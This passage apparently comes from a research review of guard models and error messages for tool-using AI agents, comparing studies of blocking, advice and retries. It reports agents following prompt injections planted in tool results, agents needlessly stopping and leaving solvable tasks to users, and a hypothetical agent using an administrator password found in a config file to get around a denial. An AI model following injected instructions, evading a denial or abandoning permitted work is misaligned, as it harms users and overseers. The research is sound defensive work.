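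AgentVisor could keep its single revision and still check the result. If the revised transfer named Bob as the recipient, the harness would execute it. Otherwise, the harness would block it and ask Alice. This would require one more visor call after each block, but the agent wouldn't have to write a third version.

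## Guard models that advise the agent, and a test of whether the advice is used

The feedback from MetaPermit and AgentVisor follows a fixed structure. Other research guards use a language model to write advice in ordinary prose, much as Cursor's reviewer does, so the text can fit the call and the task. The effect of this advice is harder to measure, because a guard that blocks dangerous calls makes the agent safer even if the agent ignores the explanation. An improvement over an unguarded agent is therefore little evidence that the advice worked. A fair test would block the same calls and change only the text, and few researchers have run one.

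### Advice with a limited number of retries

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a guard of this kind on an agent that operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The users' requests were harmless, but the researchers set up each computer so that an obvious way of doing the task would cause damage. In one task, the user asks for a copy of `file1` in each of three folders, one of which already contains a different file with that name. An ordinary copy does what the user asked but overwrites the old file. The safe solution is to save the copy in that folder under another name.

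Before each action, the guard receives the user's request, the proposed action, a screenshot and a text description of the items on the screen. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a brief explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The agent has two retries. If the guard rejects both, the run ends and counts as a failure. The guard is prompted to explain its decision and how the action could do harm, but not to suggest a safer alternative, so the agent usually has to find one itself.

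The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

| Outcome in 45 tasks | No guard | Guard with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Task completed, but with a safety violation | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Run ended at the retry limit | Not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

Only three outcomes changed with the guard. One unsafe run became a safe success, while another unsafe run and a run that had succeeded without the guard both ended at the retry limit. So at most one run in 45 shows an agent using the advice to find a safe solution, and that change might have been due to chance.

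The advice had little chance to help because the guard missed most of the dangers. In a separate test of single actions, the guard classified about 80% correctly overall but only half of those from these modified tasks. In the copying task, for example, a guard that looks only at the screen can't warn about the old file unless the screen shows it.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a framework designed for tasks that contain both a legitimate request and an attacker's instruction. Its guard can let a call proceed, have the agent revise it, or have the agent refuse the whole task. A request for revision includes the blocked call and the guard's analysis, which covers what the user wants, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, what the call would do, how it departs from the user's goal, and whether earlier tool results contained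 planted instructions. The request follows a fixed template that tells the agent to treat the analysis as authoritative and lists the tools it has already run. The refusal message tells the agent to call no more tools and explain why it can't comply. The agent therefore knows whether to try again, which many denial messages leave unclear.

Unlike AgentVisor, TRIAD checks every revised call. The guard reviews at most three proposals per step, and if it asks for a revision each time, the run ends without executing the last one. Sun and colleagues found that of 1,885 requests for revision, 93.4% led to a decision to proceed or refuse after one more round and 4.1% after two, while 2.5% reached the limit. Allowing more reviews would therefore help in few cases. These figures don't measure recovery, though, because a refusal also counts as a decision.

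In both designs, the retry limit applies to a single step, whereas Claude Code also counts blocks over the whole session. A hijacked agent could make two bad proposals and one acceptable one at every step without reaching the limit. If the guard keeps rejecting a safe action and the agent has no other way to do the job, the retries run out and the task fails without anyone asking the user. Sun and colleagues instructed their agents not to ask the user follow-up questions.

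### When the agent revises a call instead of refusing the task

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tool tasks. They paired each of 51 harmless tasks with each of 40 attacker instructions, which gave 2,040 cases for each way of wording the injection. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool, even if it later changed course. The agent had to complete the whole original workflow for a task to count as successful.

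They trained a 9-billion-parameter model as the guard, using analyses written by GPT-5.4. They also used the same model in the loop without this training. The table gives averages over four agents: Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

| Guard | Where the attacker's instruction was | Attack success | Task success | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | User's message | 79.9% | 15.4% | 7.0% |
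| Untrained model | User's message | 5.6% | 26.3% | 60.7% |
| Trained model | User's message | 13.0% | 64.5% | 24.7% |
| None | Tool result | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Untrained model | Tool result | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| Trained model | Tool result | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

The untrained guard stopped slightly more attacks, but largely by having agents abandon tasks they could have completed safely. The trained guard more often called for a revision, and task success rose by 38 percentage points in one setting and 46 in the other. Because it was more permissive, attacks succeeded more than twice as often as with the untrained guard when the attacker's instruction was in the user's message.

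The training changed both the guard's decisions and its explanations, so the comparison can't separate their effects. As with AgentVisor, the chance to continue may account for most of the gain. Testing the explanations alone would require keeping the trained guard's decisions and replacing its analysis with "revise this call". The agents' system prompt also included an instruction to follow the guard's guidance after an interruption, which may have made them more cooperative than agents that receive such a message without prior instruction.

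Agents that rarely follow injections have less to gain. GPT-5.1 called the attacker's tool in 27.4% of the cases with a planted tool result, and TRIAD reduced this to 11.4%, but task success rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%. The checks also increased the average step time from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with Qwen3-32B as the agent.

### Taking the reasons out of the message

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the advice. Its guard, TS-Guard, is a model with about 7 billion parameters that reads the history and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and how safe the call is. The harness adds this output to the agent's context before the call runs, so the agent can change its plan.

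They first compared this approach with LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework that ends the run when it detects an attack. Both systems used TS-Guard in the version of the test shown here.

| Agent | Response to a flagged call | Attack success on AgentDojo | Task success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Advise and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |
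| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the run | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Advise and continue | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Letting the agent continue preserved more of the users' tasks and allowed almost no additional attacks. Here too, the gain may come from the chance to continue rather than the advice. LlamaFirewall also used a separate input filter, which may have ended some runs.

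The second comparison kept the loop but gave some agents TS-Guard's full output and others only its safety rating. The agents, all running Qwen2.5-14B, faced instructions planted in tool results on Agent Security Bench and openly harmful requests on the AgentHarm benchmark.

| What the agent received | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guard) | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
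| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

Attack success fell by 80 percentage points, about 60 of them from the rating alone. The rest of the guard's output contributed another 19 and raised task success by nearly six points. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can use a guard's reasons. Telling the agent that its call is connected to a planted instruction lets it know which text to disregard. If it learns only that the call is unsafe, it may keep trying to carry out the same instruction.

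Attacks succeeded surprisingly often with the rating alone, though. TS-Guard detected about 94% of unsafe calls in a test of individual calls from the same benchmark. If the harness had refused every call that TS-Guard flagged, shortening the message should not have let a quarter of the attacks succeed unless the agents tried many times. More likely, agents could go ahead with flagged calls. Mou and colleagues describe the feedback as a signal added to the context and acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take it fully into account. If agents could go ahead, the advice also had to stop unsafe calls, and the same text might prevent far fewer attacks in a system that already blocks those calls.

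The test also had no condition in which the agent received a long message without useful reasons, so the length of the full output may have contributed to the result. Mou and colleagues found that the agent's word choices became less predictable after feedback. They interpret this as a search for safer actions, but a confusing message could also make word choices less predictable.

Sun and colleagues got much worse results from ToolSafe. With instructions planted in tool results, task success fell from 57.7% without a guard to 10.1% with ToolSafe for Kimi 2.5, and from 36.4% to 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Mou and colleagues' own tests on that benchmark, task success rose for both agents tested. Part of the difference may come from how the two systems handle tool calls. ToolSafe expects the agent to write its calls as plain text in a particular format. GPT-5.1 used another format so often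 that Sun and colleagues reported no results for it, and the other models could have scored lower because they sometimes did the same.

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) also added advice to an existing block, but their results are less encouraging. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which develops the guard. They tested it with four commercial models on 400 scenarios in areas such as banking, health records and system administration.

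| Guard | Unsafe tool calls executed | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check of each proposed tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| The same check, with feedback for revising the plan | 7.1% | 71.3% |

Checking the calls significantly reduced unsafe executions. Adding feedback lowered the rate by another 0.6 percentage points, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). For one of the four models, GPT-5.3, the rate was slightly higher with feedback.

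In a system that enforces its blocks, the share of unsafe executions is a poor measure of whether advice helps. Useful advice should help more agents find an acceptable way to finish the task, but task completion hardly changed either.

### Optional and enforced predictions

Some harm appears only several steps after the action that caused it, so researchers have built guards that use a language model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology compared three settings to test whether agents benefit from these predictions.

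With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgment, within the environment's ordinary permissions. With optional advice, the agent decides whether to ask the predictor for a risk score and comments on an action, and what to do with the answer. In the enforced setting, the guard gets a prediction for each action its settings require it to check. A program called a gate then uses the prediction to either allow the action or send it back with feedback for revision, and the guard checks the revised action too.

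The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office workflows with limits on which tools, data and recipients an agent may use. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent violates one of these limits. Its completion score uses the same scale and gives partial credit. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
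|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional advice raised the safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. Qwen3.5-27B's score also fell by 5.9 points when it could consult Gemini instead of a copy of itself, and by 4.8 points when it could consult DeepSeek. Enforcement raised safety for all four agents but lowered completion for three.

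The enforced setting differed from the optional one both in blocking actions and in giving agents advice they hadn't asked for. When advice was optional, agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of tasks.

Enforcement worked less well on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. It raised the share of runs counted as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points for the other three agents.

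The enforced setting also uses many more tokens, because each check includes the policies and much of the history, and each block requires a new proposal. On the digital tasks, the average run used about 850,000 tokens, 6.3 times as many as without predictions. On the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. Optional advice roughly doubled token use on the digital tasks.

### Many changed actions, few recorded corrections

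Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents did after optional advice on the digital tasks. Agents proposed a different action after 88% to 95% of the consultations the researchers could track, depending on the model. But the researchers recorded a correction from an unsafe action to a safe one in only 0% to 20% of cases. They interpret this as a sign that agents react to a prediction without using it correctly.

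The two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of consultations that the researchers could link to a later action. The second is a separately recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections, not the share of changed actions that became safer. Only unsafe actions can be corrected this way, so if most of the original actions were already safe, a low count of corrections would not show that the agents misused the advice.

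The counts behind the second rate also seem to be very small. The non-zero values for the digital tasks, 12.50%, 16.67% and 20.00%, match one correction in eight, six and five cases. The two non-zero values for the household tasks, 6.67% and 5.88%, match one correction in 15 and one in 17. If each figure represents a single correction, one more would double it, and one fewer would reduce it to zero. The results show that agents often change course after advice, but they are weak evidence about how often the change is an improvement.

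### Irrelevant and reversed feedback

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether agents use the advice. They kept the enforced setting and altered the predictor's feedback in five ways.

| Alteration | Explanation | Judgment that the action is or isn't risky | Numerical risk score | Policy information and suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Removed | Kept | Removed | Removed |
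| Irrelevant | Replaced with unrelated text | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Filler | Replaced with empty phrases of similar length | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Corrupt | Key words damaged | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Full inversion | Reversed | Reversed | Moved across the gate's threshold | Changed to match |

An irrelevant message might be that the workspace contains several folders and documents. A corrupted message might have random characters in place of "personal identifiers", the words the agent needs in order to know what to remove.

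The results for Qwen3.5-27B are the most detailed.

| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Compared with normal feedback, irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49 points. Reversed feedback produced an even higher safety score, but the agent completed very little. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain can persist when the predictions contain no useful information, so it doesn't prove that the agent used them.

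That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is less informative about wording than it seems. The harness alters the feedback before the gate acts on it, so an alteration can change which actions run as well as what the agent reads. Under full inversion, the gate blocks actions that the predictor rates as safe and allows those it rates as risky. Most actions in an ordinary task are harmless, so the agent can barely proceed and has few opportunities to break a rule. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, full inversion gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. These scores result from the inverted gate, so they can't show whether the agent acted on the reversed text.

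The empty, irrelevant and filler versions keep the judgment of whether the action is risky but remove the numerical score. In at least one household run, the gate allowed an action because its score was below the 0.7 threshold, although the predictor had flagged a hazard. Without a score, the gate would have to use the remaining judgment, which might give a different result. Part of the difference between normal and irrelevant feedback could therefore come from the gate.

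Only the corrupt version leaves both the judgment and the score intact, which makes it the best test of the text's effect. Corrupted feedback lowered completion for both GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini, but it raised safety for GLM-5.3-Flash and lowered it for Gemini. It's unclear how much useful advice was left, because this version is supposed to keep the suggested actions but the published example damages one of them.

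The drop in completion suggests that agents do use some of the content. After a block, an agent that reads "remove the personal identifiers" can edit the report and publish it. An agent that reads about folders and documents has to guess, and may leave the report unpublished. That lowers its completion score but avoids a possible violation, so the less informative message can lead to a higher safety score. If so, much of the safety comes from the block itself, and the text helps the agent finish its work.

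In the ToolSafe comparison, task success was also higher with reasons than with the rating alone, by nearly six percentage points. The large effect on attacks in that comparison probably depends on agents being able to ignore the guard. In Sankar and colleagues' comparison, where the guard enforced every denial, explanations had no clear effect on task success. Advice can therefore help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and a better safety score is not enough to show a benefit.

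Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing predictions with actual results, which they got by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Compared with normal predictions, this raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score stayed at about 85, and its completion score fell by four points. The gate also received these results, so Gemini's improvement may come from better decisions about what to block. Testing one action also can't rule out a violation later in the task.

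### A zero-risk forecast as reassurance

Optional advice can cause harm when the predictor misses a danger. In one recorded run, an agent had prepared a compliance report and consulted the predictor because filing the report was irreversible. The predictor found no violations and gave a risk score of zero. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a violation of a rule on access to neighboring cases.

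The agent had already written the report and might have filed it without the forecast, so this run doesn't prove that the advice caused the violation. It does show how a precaution can become a formality. The agent recognized the right moment to be careful, but it asked another model instead of rechecking the access rules itself. In a similar run, an agent published a document after a zero-risk forecast without another check, but its earlier checks already supported publication, and the evaluator found no violation.

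A forecast of zero risk was weak evidence of safety. When Zhao and colleagues tested predictors on recorded tasks, several missed many of the risky actions but still had high overall accuracy because most actions were harmless. They were often worse at predicting risks several actions ahead, although predicting those risks is the main reason to use a predictor. "No violation found under the rules supplied" would be a more accurate message than a zero, and it would give the agent a reason to consider which rules the predictor hadn't received.

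In one case, the advice was also contradictory. An agent about to submit a dispute received a risk score of zero, which implied that the action was fine, but it also received the instruction "Regenerate your own safer next action within the current role and task scope." The agent quoted both, concluded that the advice was essentially clean, and submitted the dispute as planned. The evaluator recorded a violation in that run too.

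Following the advice didn't guarantee a good result either. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor reported that the strip was still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold, so the gate allowed the action. The agent poured the water, and the run failed both the safety check and the final check of the task.

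## Error messages that tell the agent to do something it cannot do

In Zhao and colleagues' household task, the guard recommended switching off a power strip, which the agent had no way to do. Ordinary error messages often contain such advice because they were written for a different reader. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined error texts from MCP servers, the programs that supply outside tools to an agent, and tested what agents do with them.

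Many of these servers are thin wrappers around web services built for programmers. A programmer who reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" can open a terminal and run the command, as can a coding agent with a shell, but a chat assistant that can only call the server's tools can't. The server can't reliably tell which of them will read the message. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires every request to identify the client software and the protocol features it supports, but that doesn't normally reveal whether the agent has a terminal.

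### Next steps in 150 servers

Xu and Wu studied the 150 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub that had public source code, used an official MCP library and had received an update in the past year. In each server, they identified up to 30 places where a failing tool returns text to the model. Nearly all of the 3,001 messages give the cause of the failure, and about a third add a next step.

| Messages | All errors | Credential, permission and rate-limit errors |
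|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,001 | 209 |
| With a next step | 949 | 128 |
| With a next step that depends on the caller | 477 | 99 |

A step depends on the caller if it is right only under conditions the server can't observe, such as the caller's tools, login or permissions. OpenAI's Codex agents assigned these labels from the source code, following a written codebook. Xu and Wu don't report how often a person would have agreed with the labels, so the counts are approximate.

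An agent that has only MCP tools cannot carry out 93 of the 99 caller-dependent steps in the last column. These 93 steps require a configuration change (55), a visit to a web page (24), a terminal command (13) or a wait (1). For credential errors, 62 of 67 next steps require one of the first three. For rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many, 20 of 30 next steps are to wait and retry, and none specifies which call to repeat.

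The server also had a tool that could fix the login in only 12 of those 62 credential cases, and those 12 came from five servers. In the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools couldn't fix the login no matter what message it got, and could at best pass the instruction on to the user. Xu and Wu's experiment reproduces the rarer situation, in which the agent has the right tool but the message directs it to do something else.

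### One failure, six texts

The scenarios come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks in simulated services. Xu and Wu replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and saved the state of the services. They then continued from the same point with different error texts, which Sankar and colleagues' comparison of denials did not do. They returned every text as the result of the failed call, which separates the effect of wording from that of placement.

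In scenario S016, the agent logged in to a ticket service earlier in the conversation, but the session has since ended. The agent tries to create a ticket and receives one of six texts.

| Kind of text | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Generic | Operation failed. |
| Cause | create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists. |
| Correct step, general wording | The cause, then: Please re-authorize to continue. |
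| Correct step, tool named | The cause, then: Call ticket_login first. |
| Wrong step that the agent can carry out | The cause, then: Call close_ticket first. |
| Step that the agent can't carry out | The cause, then: Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth |

To recover, the agent has to log in again with the same credentials and repeat the call. Xu and Wu counted a run as recovered if every service ended the turn in the state that the benchmark's reference solution produces.

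They built 24 scenarios for each of seven failure types, 168 in all. Five OpenAI models ran each scenario three times with each text, for 15,120 runs. The agents had no terminal, browser or clock, and could make up to eight tool calls after the error.

### A terminal command for an agent without a terminal

On expired credentials, the terminal command did a lot of damage.

| Model | Cause alone | Cause and terminal command | Cause and login tool |
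|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| Mean | 82% | 45% | 84% |

"Operation failed." led to recovery in 61% of runs, so the message with a cause and a command did worse than one with no information. Naming the login tool hardly improved recovery over giving the cause alone, since most agents could work out that they needed to log in, but it reduced tool calls from 3.3 to 2.9 per run.

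A wrong instruction did little harm if the agent could follow it. When the message was "Call close_ticket first" or an equivalent, agents still recovered in 81% of runs. An agent can try such a call, find that it doesn't help, and then log in. When the message gave a terminal command, which the agents couldn't run, 55% of runs ended without a repair.

The repair rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the five models, fell from 75% to 6%. When the error message gave the terminal command, the model averaged 0.6 tool calls per run, so it often made none. It failed to make the repair in 68 of 72 runs. In 48 of those, its final message left the problem to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in, although the login tool was in its list.

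Xu and Wu conclude that the loss grows with the model's capability. GPT-5.5 lost 18 percentage points, Luna (the smallest GPT-6 model) lost 26, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 35, GPT-6 Sol lost 39, and Astra lost 69. But most of that trend comes from Astra. Three of the other four models recovered in 57% or 58% of runs with the command, and GPT-5.5's loss is smaller partly because it did worse with the cause alone. All five models also come from one company, so the results can't show whether other companies' strongest models behave like Astra.

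### Why Astra may have stopped

Xu and Wu call this behavior literal compliance. They say a model that gives written instructions a lot of weight treats the suggested step as the fix, and when it can't carry out that step, it hands the task back instead of looking for another way.

The companies' guidance fits this explanation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads, and more likely to stop and ask the user a question. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* adds that it may stop at a boundary where the user would have been happy for it to continue. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, though Xu and Wu didn't test any Claude model. This guidance all concerns instructions that a developer or user chose to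 give the agent. The experiment didn't separately test whether Astra gives an outsider's error text the same weight, so that remains an inference.

Another possible cause is that the command in the test was for a Reddit tool, while the failed call belonged to an unrelated service such as ticketing. A careful model might conclude that someone had misconfigured the connection and therefore leave it to the user. Testing a command with the right service's name would help separate the two explanations.

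Handing the problem to the user is also not always a failure. The user may well have a terminal, and a clear request to sign in is much better than a made-up ticket number. The benchmark scores the two the same because it checks only the state of the services at the end of the turn. In these scenarios, though, the agent already had the credentials and the tool, so the user would have been doing work the agent could do.

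OpenAI suggests prompting Astra to be more persistent, except when an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. Such a prompt might help Astra complete some of the tasks it failed here, but Xu and Wu didn't try it, and a general instruction to persist could do harm after a final denial. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The change that made it better at this may also have made it more ready to stop, which is why it failed these tasks.

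### Advice to wait, for an agent without a clock

Agents did even worse with the standard advice on rate limits. They recovered in 6% of runs after the message "Wait before retrying.", which Xu and Wu took from GitHub's server. When the message named the call to repeat, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again", agents recovered in 88% of runs, with about one extra tool call per run.

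The agents had no clock, so they couldn't wait in either case. With the longer text they made the call again, and it worked because the simulated service accepted a repeated call at once. A real service would probably refuse an immediate retry and might count it toward the limit. The 88% therefore measures how often the wording got agents to call again, and recovery on a real service could be much lower.

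The missing wait also explains why agents recovered in 59% of runs after the message "Operation failed." but in only 5% when the message gave the rate limit as the cause. Agents that didn't know what was wrong often just tried again, which worked in the simulator. Those that knew about the limit mostly stopped, which Xu and Wu note is consistent with the web standards for this error. On a live service, stopping may be the better choice.

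The harness could do the waiting instead of the model. Mehan (2026) points out in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* that web services can send the required delay in a field called `Retry-After`, which software can read without interpreting a sentence. MCP's ordinary error result has no standard field for this. If it had one, the harness could wait for the stated time and resend the call without any action from the model, provided that repeating the call was safe.

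### When the fault is visible in the call

The wording made little difference when the agent could see the mistake in its own call.

| Failure | Generic | Cause | Impossible step | Wrong step | Correct step, general | Correct step, tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 86% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
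| Missing resource | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 45% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 8% | 66% | 6% | 88% |

In the first four rows, every error text came within four points of the generic one. For example, an agent that had sent "40 gallons" to a tool that expects a number could find the mistake without the error text, by comparing its call with the tool's description, and a useless suggestion didn't distract it.

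This seems to conflict with the MCP maintainers' reason for showing validation errors to the model, which was that the model can't correct its call without them. But their example involves a fact that the call doesn't contain. According to Model Context Protocol, when a user gives only a day and month for a flight, Cursor typically fills in 2024 and repeats the same request three times without learning why it fails. The date is well formed, so the agent can recognize the fault only if it knows today's date. A good message supplies the missing fact. In an example from Model Context Protocol's TypeScript guide, the agent asks for a note called "drafts" and receives a list of the notes that exist, so it can choose one of them.

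A guard's denial usually concerns this kind of fact too. Ana's agent can't tell from `rm -rf build/cache/old` that the path leads to a shared folder. So the rows where wording mattered are probably a better guide to denial messages than the rows where it didn't.

### Permission to make the repair

The missing-permission scenarios are the closest to a guard's refusal. The agent is logged in, but the service rejects one tool until the agent logs in again. When the error message gave only the cause, no agent recovered. Adding "Please re-authorize to continue." raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%.

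These recoveries count as successes only because the agent was allowed to log in. It had already used the credentials for that service earlier in the conversation, and Xu and Wu designed the scenario so that a new login lifted the refusal.

After a final denial, the same wording could do harm. Suppose Ana's account has no right to delete files from the shared cache, and the storage service returns "Permission denied. Call storage_login first." If the agent logs in as Ana again, it wastes two calls and is still denied. Only someone else's login would help, and an agent trying hard to follow the instruction might use an administrator's password it found in a configuration file. The right response here is to stop and report, so the 0% recovery rate after messages that gave only the cause would be a perfect result. Xu and Wu's score can't count stopping as a success, because every scenario has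 a permitted repair.

Mehan distinguishes between knowing how to make a repair, having the values it needs, and having the authority to make it. He collected 21 failures from ten live MCP servers and found that none of the error results gave a complete repair that software could carry out. The sample is small, Mehan coded it alone, and it contains no rate limits or outages, but his point about authority doesn't depend on the counts. A server's error message can include a claim that a retry is safe or that a login will help, but the server has no information about what the user has allowed, so the software on the agent's side has to check such claims against its own rules.

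The other failures in Xu and Wu's experiment are malformed calls, expired sessions and service limits. None of them is a refusal on safety grounds, which agents may treat differently.

### Deleting next steps from other people's errors

An agent's developer usually can't rewrite the error messages on a server someone else maintains, but they can edit each message before the model reads it. Xu and Wu gave each error message to GPT-6 Luna with a short instruction to remove every sentence about what to do next, keep every sentence about what went wrong, and add nothing.

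They tried this on the 96 expired-credential texts that contained a next step. Luna cut every text down to just the statement of the cause. Average recovery for the texts with the terminal command rose from 45% to 82%, the same as for texts that had only ever stated the cause, and Astra's recovery returned to 75%. Where the deleted step had been correct, recovery fell by less than two percentage points, which may be due to chance.

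The test texts were easy to edit because they always put the cause and the next step in separate sentences. In the survey, 185 of the 949 messages with a next step did not cleanly separate the two. In the remaining 764, the filter removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the message word for word in only 548. Xu and Wu don't report how much useful detail the other edits lost. Running the filter on all 949 messages cost only nine US cents.

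Deleting a step from an error message is a bad idea when the agent needs that step. If a rate-limit or missing-permission error gave only the cause, the agent would get a text that led to recovery in 5% or 0% of runs. Deletion would also hurt in the 50 surveyed credential cases where the server has no repair tool, because the user needs the command that the filter removes. A harness could save the deleted sentence and show it to the user.

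Developers also shouldn't run their own guard's denials through this filter. It would delete "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", which a LeanGuard agent needs, and "Do not delete this folder by any other command", which may be the only thing stopping Ana's agent from looking for a way around the block. Xu and Wu also didn't test the filter on next steps written by attackers, who would try to get past it.

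### Choosing a step for the reader

These results imply that an error message should name an action that is available to the agent reading it and that the agent is allowed to take. For an MCP server, the safest choice is a call to one of the server's own tools, because every caller can use those. A rate-limit message can tell the agent to retry the failed call, and an expired-login message can name the login tool, if there is one.

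Classifying the failure for the model isn't enough. Mehan gave two small models the 21 failures and asked them to choose among responses such as repairing the request, authenticating or stopping. Llama 3.2 chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 attempts with the original error, 39 when he added a code for the cause, and all 105 when he added a sentence with the recommended action. The last result mainly shows that the model followed an instruction containing the answer. But the results give some reason to doubt that a label alone, such as the "[Production Deploy]" that Claude Code returns, is enough for a weaker model.

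If only a person can take a step, the server can ask that person to take it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a tool can respond to a call by requesting input, such as the user's GitHub username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. For a login on an outside website, MCP has a mode that directs the user to the page. MCP's TypeScript library sends this request to the host application, so the model isn't told to open a page it can't open.

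A guard's developer can fit the message to the agent's situation more easily than a server's developer can, because the harness has information about which tools the agent has and whether anyone is available to answer a question. If Ana is at her desk and has the authority to approve the deletion, the denial can end with "Ask Ana whether to delete /srv/shared/cache/old." If the same agent runs overnight, nobody will answer, so the message should be "Nobody can approve this now. Leave the folder and list it in your report."

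## Where the message appears and whether the agent stops

Xu and Wu varied the words of an error message but always returned it in the same place. Woo and colleagues gave agents the same words in different parts of the conversation and counted how often the next action was correct. The position changed how often most of the models retried a call that should have been retried. For two Llama models, it also determined whether the agent accepted a refusal.

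### Four variables and five forms

When a harness tells an agent that a tool call failed, it can vary four things. It can leave the error in the tool result or restate it in a note inside a user message (placement). It can add a sentence about what to do next (guidance). It can keep the failed call and its result or delete them (retained history). It can attach the note to an existing message or put it in a new user message after the failure (turn structure).

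Woo and colleagues vary the guidance by the kind of failure. After a temporary fault, they tell the agent that a retry should work, and after a malformed call, they tell it to correct the value. After a refusal, they tell it that neither a retry nor different arguments will help and that it should inform the user.

Suppose Ana asks for the September sales figures and the sales service returns HTTP 403, the standard code for a forbidden request. The table shows what the model would read in each form, with the guidance shortened to "Don't retry. Tell the user."

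| Form | Ana's message | Failed call and its result | New user message after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Get the September sales. | `get_sales(9)` returned "403 Forbidden." | None |
| C1 | Get the September sales. | `get_sales(9)` returned "403 Forbidden. Don't retry. Tell the user." | None |
| C2 | Get the September sales. Note from the tool runtime: get_sales(9) failed with 403 Forbidden. Don't retry. Tell the user. | Deleted | None |
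| C3 | Get the September sales. | `get_sales(9)` returned "403 Forbidden." | Note from the tool runtime: get_sales(9) failed with 403 Forbidden. Don't retry. Tell the user. |
| C4 | Get the September sales. | Deleted | Note from the tool runtime: get_sales(9) failed with 403 Forbidden. Don't retry. Tell the user. |

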